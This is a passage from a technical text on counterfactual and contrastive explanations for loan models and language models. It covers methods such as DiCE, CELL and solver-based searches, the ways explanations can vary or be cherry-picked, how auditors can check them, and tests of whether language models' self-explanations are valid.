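Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, y′ the target output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original. Unlike training, this search keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The search can stop at an input that is better than nearby inputs but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs and keep the best result.

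They suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas adding up squared changes tends to spread small changes over all of them.

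The choice of distance made a large difference in their experiment on law students. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades (GPA), law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. The table shows which input changes would have raised one Black student's predicted grade from below average to the average.

| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Student's actual data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
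| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes divided by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first measure counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, so the search raised the GPA to 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. The search also returned values such as −0.3 for race until the researchers restricted it to its two recorded values, 0 and 1.

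With race restricted in this way, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the sample changed the students' race, and those for the three white students did not. Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant for the white students, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features a decision depends on.

### Three smallest changes to one loan application

The declined applicant, (2, 3, 0), is 2 points short of the 20 needed for approval. Suppose income bands and years can take fractional values. If only income changes, the score is 9a, which reaches 20 at a = 20/9, or about 2.22. If only the credit record changes, the score is 2b², which reaches 20 at b = √10, or about 3.16. If only g changes, from 0 to 1, the score is 22. To compare the changes, assume the typical spread is 1 band for income and 0.5 years for the credit record.

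| Change | Raw size | Size divided by spread | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 2.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Credit record rises to 3.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Group membership becomes 1 | 1 | Counted as 1 | 1 |

The credit-record change is the smallest of the three by raw distance, but the income change is smaller once the distances are divided by the spreads. All three change the same number of features. If the applicant can move only by whole bands and whole years, the raw sizes are also equal, at 1 each.

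Minimising squared distance gives yet another answer, which is to raise income by about 0.08 and the credit record by about 0.10 together. The straight-line distance for this combined change is 0.13, shorter than for any of the single changes.

The table counts the change in group membership, g, as 1 by convention, because the formula divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is 0 if more than half of past applicants have the same value of g.

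A lender could therefore truthfully describe several different changes as the smallest. "Smallest" has no definite meaning until the lender states the distance measure, including the spreads and how it treats categories. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the measure determines whether gender appears in the explanation. A 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Of five changes that would get her the loan, the one affecting the fewest features is to earn €28,000 and be a man. The closest by scaled distance is to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the change that includes being a man.

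### How the search works

Gradient search follows the slope of the output towards the target. Like Integrated Gradients, it needs a model with usable gradients.

The program DiCE extends this approach to several counterfactuals at once, so that a person has a choice. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise the following for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ:

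(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The loss falls to zero once the output is far enough past the threshold, so it does not push the search any further. The determinant, det(K), rewards variety among the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are 1 apart. After the search, DiCE takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and restores them to their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

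Another version of DiCE needs only query access. As Hinns and colleagues describe it, the program replaces one randomly chosen feature with the value from a random training example and checks whether the decision changes. If single replacements fail, it tries two at a time, then three, and returns the first valid result. For the declined applicant, it might return an income band of 5 only because it drew that value first.

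For small models, a solver can prove whether changing a given set of features could alter the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a procedure for finding a set with no unnecessary features. The procedure translates the model into constraints and starts with every feature free to change. It then fixes each feature in turn at its original value, and the solver checks whether the remaining free features can still flip the decision. If they can't, the procedure frees that feature again. The features left free at the end are all needed, because fixing any one of them would make a flip impossible.

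Even so, the answer can depend on the order in which the features are taken. In the loan model, the order income, credit record, group membership leaves only group membership free to change, while the reverse order leaves only income. Both answers are provably minimal, in that no feature can be dropped, but only the first reveals that the model uses group membership.

A second round of solver calls finds which unchanged features must keep their values to guarantee the new decision. For example, if the applicant's income rises to 2.23 bands, the credit record must stay at 3 years, but group membership can take either value.

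Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with DiCE, with Wachter and colleagues' method, and with Growing Spheres, which samples inputs at increasing distances from the original. They used 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, made by tree ensembles and by neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters.

| Method | Valid results, trees | Features changed, trees (mean) | Valid results, networks | Features changed, networks (mean) |
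|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |

The solver took an average of about 2 seconds per explanation for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. These models are tiny by current standards, so these times are weak evidence about larger ones. On about a fifth of the neural-network predictions, DiCE found a counterfactual that changed fewer features than the solver's. The solver guarantees that no feature in its answer is superfluous, but a different set of features might be smaller.

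### Few, realistic and achievable changes

Minimizing distance alone can produce strange suggestions, so many methods add constraints. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, tested 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. The method of Wachter and colleagues stayed close to the original input but could produce combinations of values that are rare in real data. Its short distances are consistent with its poor result in the solver comparison, because twenty tiny changes can add up to a short distance. Two methods that model the distribution of the data, PPCEF and CCHVAE, produced realistic counterfactuals that were almost always valid, though not the closest.

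High scores on such measures don't guarantee that people will find an explanation good. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared the measures with participants' ratings on three datasets and found generally weak associations that varied by dataset.

The person should also be able to make the change. DiCE lets users set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may vary. These constraints improve the advice but can hide what the model does. Mothilal and colleagues report that for one defendant in a bail dataset, the counterfactuals included being white. They note that this doesn't help the defendant but raises the question of racial bias, and they expect users to mark such features as unchangeable in practice. If the lender in the loan example does this with group membership, that feature will never appear in its explanations.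 An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore let group membership vary in the search.

Features also affect one another. For a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education, one of DiCE's counterfactuals for a higher income was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Changing each feature separately can even produce a counterfactual in which the person earns another degree while getting younger. Mothilal and colleagues propose discarding counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as the rule that earning a degree takes time.

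Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal links between features because accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and because counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data without such a model. If a lender has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, correcting the entry changes nothing else about the applicant, so it is reasonable to treat the features as independent here.

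### How many valid answers there are

Even when the model and the distance measure are fixed, there are often several closest counterfactuals to choose from. For the tree ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features, counting all values between the same two thresholds as one. The median prediction had 19 of them, and one had 17,697. These figures omit 428 predictions for which the solver reached its five-minute limit, probably including many of those with the most counterfactuals. A provider that reports one counterfactual has picked it from such a set, by a stated rule, by chance or to its own advantage.

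Counterfactuals also vary with the method used to generate them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals. In the largest comparison, *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), Brughmans, Melis and Martens generated over 192,000 explanations for 40 datasets with 12 methods, ten of them counterfactual. They describe the disagreement as alarmingly high, and found that someone choosing among several counterfactuals could pick one that includes or excludes particular features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten algorithms gave a single credit applicant widely varying explanations.

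Random seeds also affect the results. Hinns and colleagues trained a random forest on census data and used DiCE's random search to explain its predictions for 500 people. They tried 50 seeds for training and 50 for the search, once with all features open to change and once with sensitive ones held fixed. The search seed affected the average number of features changed more than the training seed did, and switching to another version of DiCE made a bigger difference than either. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the search changed fewer features on average when it could not change sensitive ones. Having more options can't make a thorough search do worse, so in those pairs the randomness of the search outweighed the effect of the restriction. Averaging over 500 people also smooths out much of the variation that any one person would face.

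Counterfactuals can differ between models that are equally accurate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that a counterfactual for one such model often fails on another. Suppose the lender replaces a × b² + 4g with 3ab + 4g, which also gives the declined applicant a score of 18. Raising income to 2.22 bands would still be enough, but the credit record would now have to reach 3.33 years. An applicant who had waited until the record reached 3.16 years would score about 19, and the new model would decline them again. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives an invented example in which one applicant needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another.

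The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies just across the decision boundary. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) argues that it may reflect only the randomness of training, in a region where equally good models disagree. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Wang and colleagues found that counterfactuals for deep neural networks often failed when the model was retrained with changes as small as new starting weights or the removal of one training example. Moving the input further past the boundary did not reliably prevent this. Counterfactuals held up better when the model was confident at the new input and its output changed slowly around it.

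### Explanation and advice

Telling an applicant "The model would have approved you if you belonged to the protected group" can reveal something true and important about a loan model, but the applicant can't use it as advice. Good advice may also reveal little about the model. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that changing a feature in a model is different from taking an action in the world. Someone who changes jobs to earn more may also have to move house, which resets their length of residence, a feature many lenders score.

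Such side effects can undo the promised result. The guarantees that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for the neural networks required, on average, about 21 unchanged features to keep their values. The datasets averaged 27 features, so most of a person's circumstances would have to stay the same while they followed the advice.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of recommendation. A counterfactual explanation identifies the closest input that the model would accept. Causal recourse identifies the easiest action that would probably get the person accepted, accounting for its effects on other features. Improvement-focused recourse identifies the easiest action that would probably make the person qualified, regardless of the model's decision.

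Advising people how to get a different decision can lead to changes in the model. Suppose a company screens software engineers with a model that has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company advises rejected candidates to get the degree or increase their activity. Getting the degree would teach them something, but GitHub activity is an effect of skill rather than a cause, and software can fake it. If many candidates fake it, activity will stop predicting skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. Candidates who increased their activity would then have gained nothing.

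König and colleagues prove that recommendations can invalidate themselves in this way when they change, or depend on, features that are effects of the outcome. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often invalidated themselves, while improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings. But improvement-focused recourse requires at least a diagram of what causes what, which a lender may not have and an auditor can't confirm by querying the model.

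With one query, an auditor can check only that a particular version of the model returns a particular decision for the changed input. The provider has to keep that version after replacing it so that auditors can still check this. A lender that wants applicants to act on the explanation would also have to promise to honour it for a stated period, since the next model may decide differently even if the counterfactual was valid and minimal.

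## Explaining why a language model gave one answer rather than another

A loan model either approves or declines, so the foil for one decision is the other. But a language model selects each token of its answer from tens of thousands of possibilities, and the explanation depends on which of them is used as the foil.

### The score of one word minus the score of another

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score ℓ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

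p(t) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it draws one at random. Dividing the probability of the fact by the probability of the foil cancels the sum, which leaves the logit difference:

ln( p(fact) / p(foil) ) = ℓ(fact) − ℓ(foil)

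A difference of 1 means that the model considers the fact about 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2, an early language model, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An attribution method with no foil usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". That word rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking". The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

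Their method applies an existing attribution score to the logit difference, D, instead of to a single logit. Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model, and ∇ᵢD is the gradient of D with respect to xᵢ.

- Contrastive gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values in ∇ᵢD. It shows how sensitive the difference is to the token but not in which direction.
- Contrastive gradient × input: xᵢ · ∇ᵢD
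- Contrastive erasure: D(x) − D(x without token i), where "without" means setting the token's numbers to zero.

The table works through erasure with invented logits.

| Prompt | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Erasure score, no foil | Foil "crying" | Foil "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 6 | 7 | | | |
| Without "from" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Without "dog" | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
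| Without "stop" | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

Erasing "from" lowers all three logits by 5, so the word has the largest score when there is no foil and a score of zero when there is one. This is Lipton's difference condition in numerical form. A score of zero means only that the word did not raise the fact's logit more than this foil's.

An auditor who can see token probabilities can calculate a similar score by deleting the word from the prompt, since the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

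### Tests against grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig tested whether the scores pick out the right words by using pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the answer. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". They ranked the words of each sentence by score and took 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word, so an average of 1 means it always came first. The table gives GPT-2's results for three of the 12 types of sentence, first without a foil and then with one.

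| Fact and foil | Random scores | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help herself / himself | 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.96 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.38 | 0.98 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.35 |

Adding a foil improved the results overall, and for most methods the improvement was larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. In the third type of sentence, the deciding word, "this", comes immediately before the prediction. Gradient × input without a foil did almost perfectly there, but it tends to favour the last word anyway. Two of the three contrastive scores did worse than random scores.

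These tests compare explanations with what a grammarian would point to, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness. A model can choose the right verb form using a different clue. In "Many people have", both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural, so a method that highlights "many" may be describing the model correctly even if a grammarian would point to "people".

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict the model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had considered more likely. They gave 4,000 answers in all. The model was right in half of the examples.

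| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised participants' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a barely statistically significant gain (p = 0.050). When the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs to understand it, participants did little better than a coin toss. For erasure, the foil raised the share of explanations people found useful by 18 points, far more than it improved their predictions.

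### Dividing the logit difference among layers

Gradient and erasure methods treat the model as a single function. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the logit difference among the parts of the network that produced it.

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this list twice. An attention block adds information from other positions, and a block called an MLP then processes the result. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the final list by a list of weights for that token, U. The final list is a sum, so in simplified form the logit difference is one too:

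D = (x⁰ + Σ aˡ + Σ mˡ) · (U(fact) − U(foil))

Here x⁰ is the starting list at the last position, and aˡ and mˡ are what the attention block and MLP of layer l add to it. Each attention block's contribution can be divided further among the positions it drew information from.

By the middle of the network, each of those positions holds a mixture of several words. ALTI-Logit estimates the mixture and divides each position's contribution among the words in proportion. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Calculating the same figure for the foil and subtracting it from 6 gives the contrastive score for "upon".

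On the grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that does not account for mixing consistently matched the expected words better than gradients or erasure did. ALTI-Logit's advantage was clearest when the deciding word was far away. In one sentence, it identified "report" as the subject that required "has" rather than "have". The three older methods missed it and gave different results from one another.

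The word scores include only what the attention blocks add, so they don't satisfy completeness. They also describe a single run and don't show what would have happened if a component had behaved differently. Activation patching tests that directly and often measures the same logit difference.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to small models' mistakes on standard tests. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and a foil that would have corrected the rest of the answer, and required a logit difference above 1. They found such a pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, but for only 17–21% of those in instruction following, coding and agentic tasks.

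In one case, a model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden commas. The word "commas" in the instruction had almost no influence against the comma, but it had a clear one in a larger model. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, one model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ was about 1.40 instead of 1.41, and no word in the prompt accounts for such an error.

The researchers checked the scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens, and masking about two was enough on average to stop the model from making its error. The scores can therefore help identify words that matter when a clean foil exists. For most of these failures, however, no single token separated the wrong answer from a right one.

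### Prompt parts that change how often a property appears

A user who asks why a chatbot's answer was insulting is comparing it with any answer that isn't insulting, not with one particular polite answer. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, handle such questions by adding a classifier that scores each response for a property, such as toxicity. The language model and the classifier together then behave like an ordinary model that takes a prompt and returns a score.

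The score still varies between runs. When prompted with "Create a horrible short story about a dog", GPT-2 usually wrote a story that the classifier rated negative, but sometimes wrote one rated positive. Without the word "horrible", the average rating rose above zero, though some stories were still rated negative. A prompt-counterfactual explanation (PCE) is therefore based on a summary of many outputs, such as their average score or the share that are toxic. It is a set of prompt parts whose removal moves this summary past a threshold.

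The search for PCEs works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times, classify the outputs and calculate the summary score. Stop if the score doesn't exceed the threshold.
2. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, run the new prompt the same number of times and calculate its score. Repeat this for every word or sentence.
3. Report each part that is enough by itself to bring the score down to the threshold.
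4. Try combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, and skip any that contain an explanation already found.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B. They used 10 outputs per prompt to study political leaning and sentiment, and 100 to study toxicity, which is rare. At 100 outputs per prompt, testing each word of a 20-word prompt separately takes 2,100 outputs, including 100 for the original prompt. Testing all 190 pairs of words would take another 19,000.

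For political leaning, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled the articles left, centre or right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in 8 out of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count to 0, but masking "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1.

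The word "to" is unlikely to have made the articles lean right. The underscores may have disrupted the prompt, in which case masking almost any word would have had an effect. OLMo's results for political leaning are consistent with this. The search found an average of 4.8 explanations per headline, out of a possible five, and nearly all of them were single words. Random masking would be a useful control here too.

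Small samples can also produce false explanations. Suppose a ten-word headline produces right-leaning articles 70% of the time, and masking any single word makes no difference. If the model writes ten articles for each masked version, there is still a 15% chance that five or fewer lean right, in which case the masked word counts as an explanation. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten words is about 80%.

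Headlines that the search had not used provide better evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in OLMo's explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts. The 100 new headlines richest in these words led to right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms reduced the rate to 31.4%. The link between these words and right-leaning articles therefore held for new prompts. But there was no test of replacing other words, so one can't tell how much of the drop to 31.4% came from rewording in general.

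The other two studies gave weaker results. OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0% of the time for new prompts built around words from the explanations, and 2.3% of the time for new prompts built around random words from the most toxic prompts. With about 100 samples in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the sentiment study, paraphrasing the sentences identified in the explanations reduced average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31.

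An auditor with query access can check a PCE by running both prompts many times. For this check, the explanation specification must include the classifier, the threshold, the temperature, the number of runs and the masking symbol. If a model tends to give the same kind of answer whatever the prompt, the search will find no explanation, because the cause is in the model.

### Searching for one contrasting response

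Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, had already developed a method that searches for changed prompts using only query access to the model. The method, CELL (contrastive explanations for large language models), masks pieces of the prompt one to three words long, has a second model fill the gaps, and sends the changed prompt to the model under study. It then scores the new response against the original, for instance by how strongly the two contradict each other or how much less helpful the new one is. In one example, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" in a question led to the opposite answer.

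CELL limits queries by concentrating on the changed prompts that score best. On long documents, the number of queries levelled off as length increased. Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and two-word pieces, it found a contradictory response for 71% of prompts by editing about a quarter of the prompt's length, and a less helpful response for 95% by editing about a fifth.

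CELL fills the gaps with new text, which reads more naturally than a row of underscores but leaves unclear whether the removal or the replacement changed the response. CELL also needs less computation than a PCE search because it evaluates each changed prompt from one response. If the model samples its outputs, that response may be a fluke. For example, if the original prompt would produce a contradictory answer 5% of the time, a search that tries 50 irrelevant edits has a 92% chance of finding at least one contradiction. An auditor should run the original prompt as many times as the search ran changed ones, and then rerun the changed prompt that the search selected.

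A hypothetical example shows how much repetition matters. A lender has a language model read applications and answer "approve" or "decline". An auditor tries the original application, a version with a comma removed and a version that leaves out the applicant's membership of a protected group.

| Application | First answer | "Decline" in 10 runs | "Decline" in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Decline | 7 | 70 |
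| Comma removed | Approve | 5 | 71 |
| Group membership removed | Approve | 4 | 40 |

After 100 runs, it is clear that removing group membership changes the model's behaviour and removing the comma doesn't. Ten runs are too few to tell the two effects apart, and the first answers alone would make them look equally important. Even if the auditor had submitted the original application twice, the two answers would have differed 42% of the time.

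### A new draw or the same draw

The applicant may still want to know whether the model would have approved them on that occasion if the application had not mentioned their group. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes two meanings this question can have when a model samples its output.

On the first, the changed prompt gets a new random draw, so the answer is the model's ordinary probability of approval for that prompt, which is 60% if the rates in the table are exact. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. Anyone with query access can estimate this probability by running the changed prompt repeatedly, and could use the result to check the model's own prediction of what it would have answered.

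On the second meaning, the prompt changes but the random draw stays the same. Computers usually sample by generating a number between 0 and 1 and assigning each possible answer a part of that range. Suppose the software lists answers alphabetically, so "approve" comes first. Numbers below 0.3 lead to approval with the original application, and numbers below 0.6 do with the changed one. The model declined the original, so the number was at least 0.3. Given that, the chance that it was below 0.6, and that the changed application would have been approved, is 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

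Now suppose the software lists the most probable answer first. A random number below 0.7 then gives "decline" for the original application, and one below 0.6 gives "approve" for the changed one. If the original application was declined, the chance that the same number would approve the changed one is 0.6/0.7, or 86%. The two systems have the same approval rate for any given prompt, so an auditor could not determine which figure is right from any number of ordinary queries.

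Two research groups, led by Chatzi and Ravfogel, avoid this ambiguity by sampling with the Gumbel-max method and keeping the random numbers, which gives 43% in this example. They chose the method for its counterfactual stability, which means that the answer can switch only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor than the original answer's. Beckers illustrates this with a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000 at random, whatever the prompt. If it picked 1, stability requires it to pick 1 again under a different prompt, while the simple semantics makes all 1,000 numbers equally likely.

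Keeping the random draw fixed makes it possible to compare models with fewer samples, because less of the difference between their answers is due to chance. Beckers argues that this is a poor general account of what a model would have said. If the software derives its random numbers from the time of day, the answer would depend on when someone ran the prompt, which has nothing to do with the model. Stability also favours answers close to the original, but a counterfactual explanation needs a different one.

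The simple semantics also suits an auditor better because popular commercial models don't let outsiders control the sampling. But it describes how often a model gives an answer, and an applicant may care about the one decision they received. To support a claim about that decision, the provider would have to record the random numbers, disclose the sampling method and let the auditor rerun the model with both. At a temperature of 0, the two meanings are the same, and a single query is enough if the software returns the same answer every time.

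## Testing a language model's own account of its decisions

A lender that uses a language model to decide applications can also ask the model why it declined someone. The lender will get a fluent answer in seconds, without choosing a baseline or running a search. But a model trained on human writing can produce the reasons a person might give for a decision, whether or not those reasons affected its own decision.

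Researchers check a model's self-explanations in two main ways, both of which need only query access. They can ask the model to edit the input so that its answer would change, then submit the edited input in a fresh session to see whether the answer does change. Or they can show the explanation to an observer and see whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

### Counterfactuals written by the model

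Programs such as CELL try many prompts to find one that changes the answer, but a model that writes its own counterfactual has to propose a prompt without trying it. Checking whether that prompt changes the answer requires a fresh session, because a model that can still see the conversation may answer in line with what it has just written.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had three tasks:

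- predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000
- predict from area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house cost more than $1.5 million
- predict from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient had heart disease

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every one. This let them find the nearest counterfactual in each case and test minimality as well as validity.

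They measured the size of a change by Gower's distance, which divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The excess distance of a counterfactual is its distance from the original input minus the distance of the nearest counterfactual. It is 0 for a minimal change and can't exceed 1.

| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
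| Valid, income task (average of all models) | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly minimal, all tasks (average of all models) | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Valid, o3 | 100% | About 40% |
| Excess distance when valid, o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When free to choose any change, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals that changed the input much more than necessary. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 described the biggest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change and explained how they would measure it, most of the edits were too small to alter the answer. The valid edits were not much larger than necessary, because they mostly came from inputs already close to the decision boundary.

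Either kind of mistake could hurt an applicant. Suppose a language model decided applications exactly as the loan model does. It might tell the declined applicant, (2, 3, 0), that it would have approved them in income band 8. That is true, since they would score 72, but it could discourage someone who needed only band 2.22. Or it might say that band 2.1 would have been enough. If the applicant then reapplied in band 2.1, they would score 18.9 and the model would decline them again.

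Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Llama 3.3 70B did no better with three other distance measures or with 20 rewordings of each request. Its predictions were also consistent, with 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals for income staying invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. The reasoning models picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic was not the obstacle for them.

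The models may have failed because they did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, and the traces often referred to the boundary of some external model. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity on the house task only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Newer work on text gives a more favourable picture. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether a statement followed from a passage. It then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its judgement, and judged the edited text afresh. The table shows how often the judgement changed with the simplest prompt. Model sizes are in billions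 of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Size | Film reviews | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 1 | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-3 | 3 | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA-3 | 8 | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA-3 | 70 | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 | 92.0% | 94.7% |
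| Qwen-2.5 | 72 | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Model size and validity had a rank correlation of 0.87 over all the prompts tested, and validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Most of the improvement had occurred by 7 or 8 billion parameters, and validity can't rise much further for the largest models.

Large models succeeded here after failing on house prices, probably because they could reverse a review without knowing where their own decision boundary lay. In an example from the paper, the edit turns a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage" into one that was engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any classifier would change its answer in response, and perhaps one of the three changes would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured minimality as closeness to the original text, because nobody can list every possible edit of a review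 to find the smallest.

The researchers also tried asking the model to list the words behind its judgement and then edit only those. This prompt produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the edits that best matched the passages people had marked as evidence, also in 15 of 20. But it did not consistently make the edits more valid. For the largest Qwen model, validity on film reviews fell from 94.0% to 82.9%. An auditor who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred this prompt, even though it made this model's explanations less faithful when tested by whether the edits worked.

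### Predicting answers from an explanation

Most self-explanations give reasons, such as "the applicant's credit record is too short", rather than naming an exact change to the input. Accurate reasons should help someone predict what the model would do in similar cases, a property called simulatability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it as follows:

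1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Show an observer the question, the answer and a counterfactual question, and ask how the model will answer the counterfactual.
3. Ask again, this time with the explanation included.
4. Put the counterfactual question to the model and score both predictions.

If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them, then

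Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

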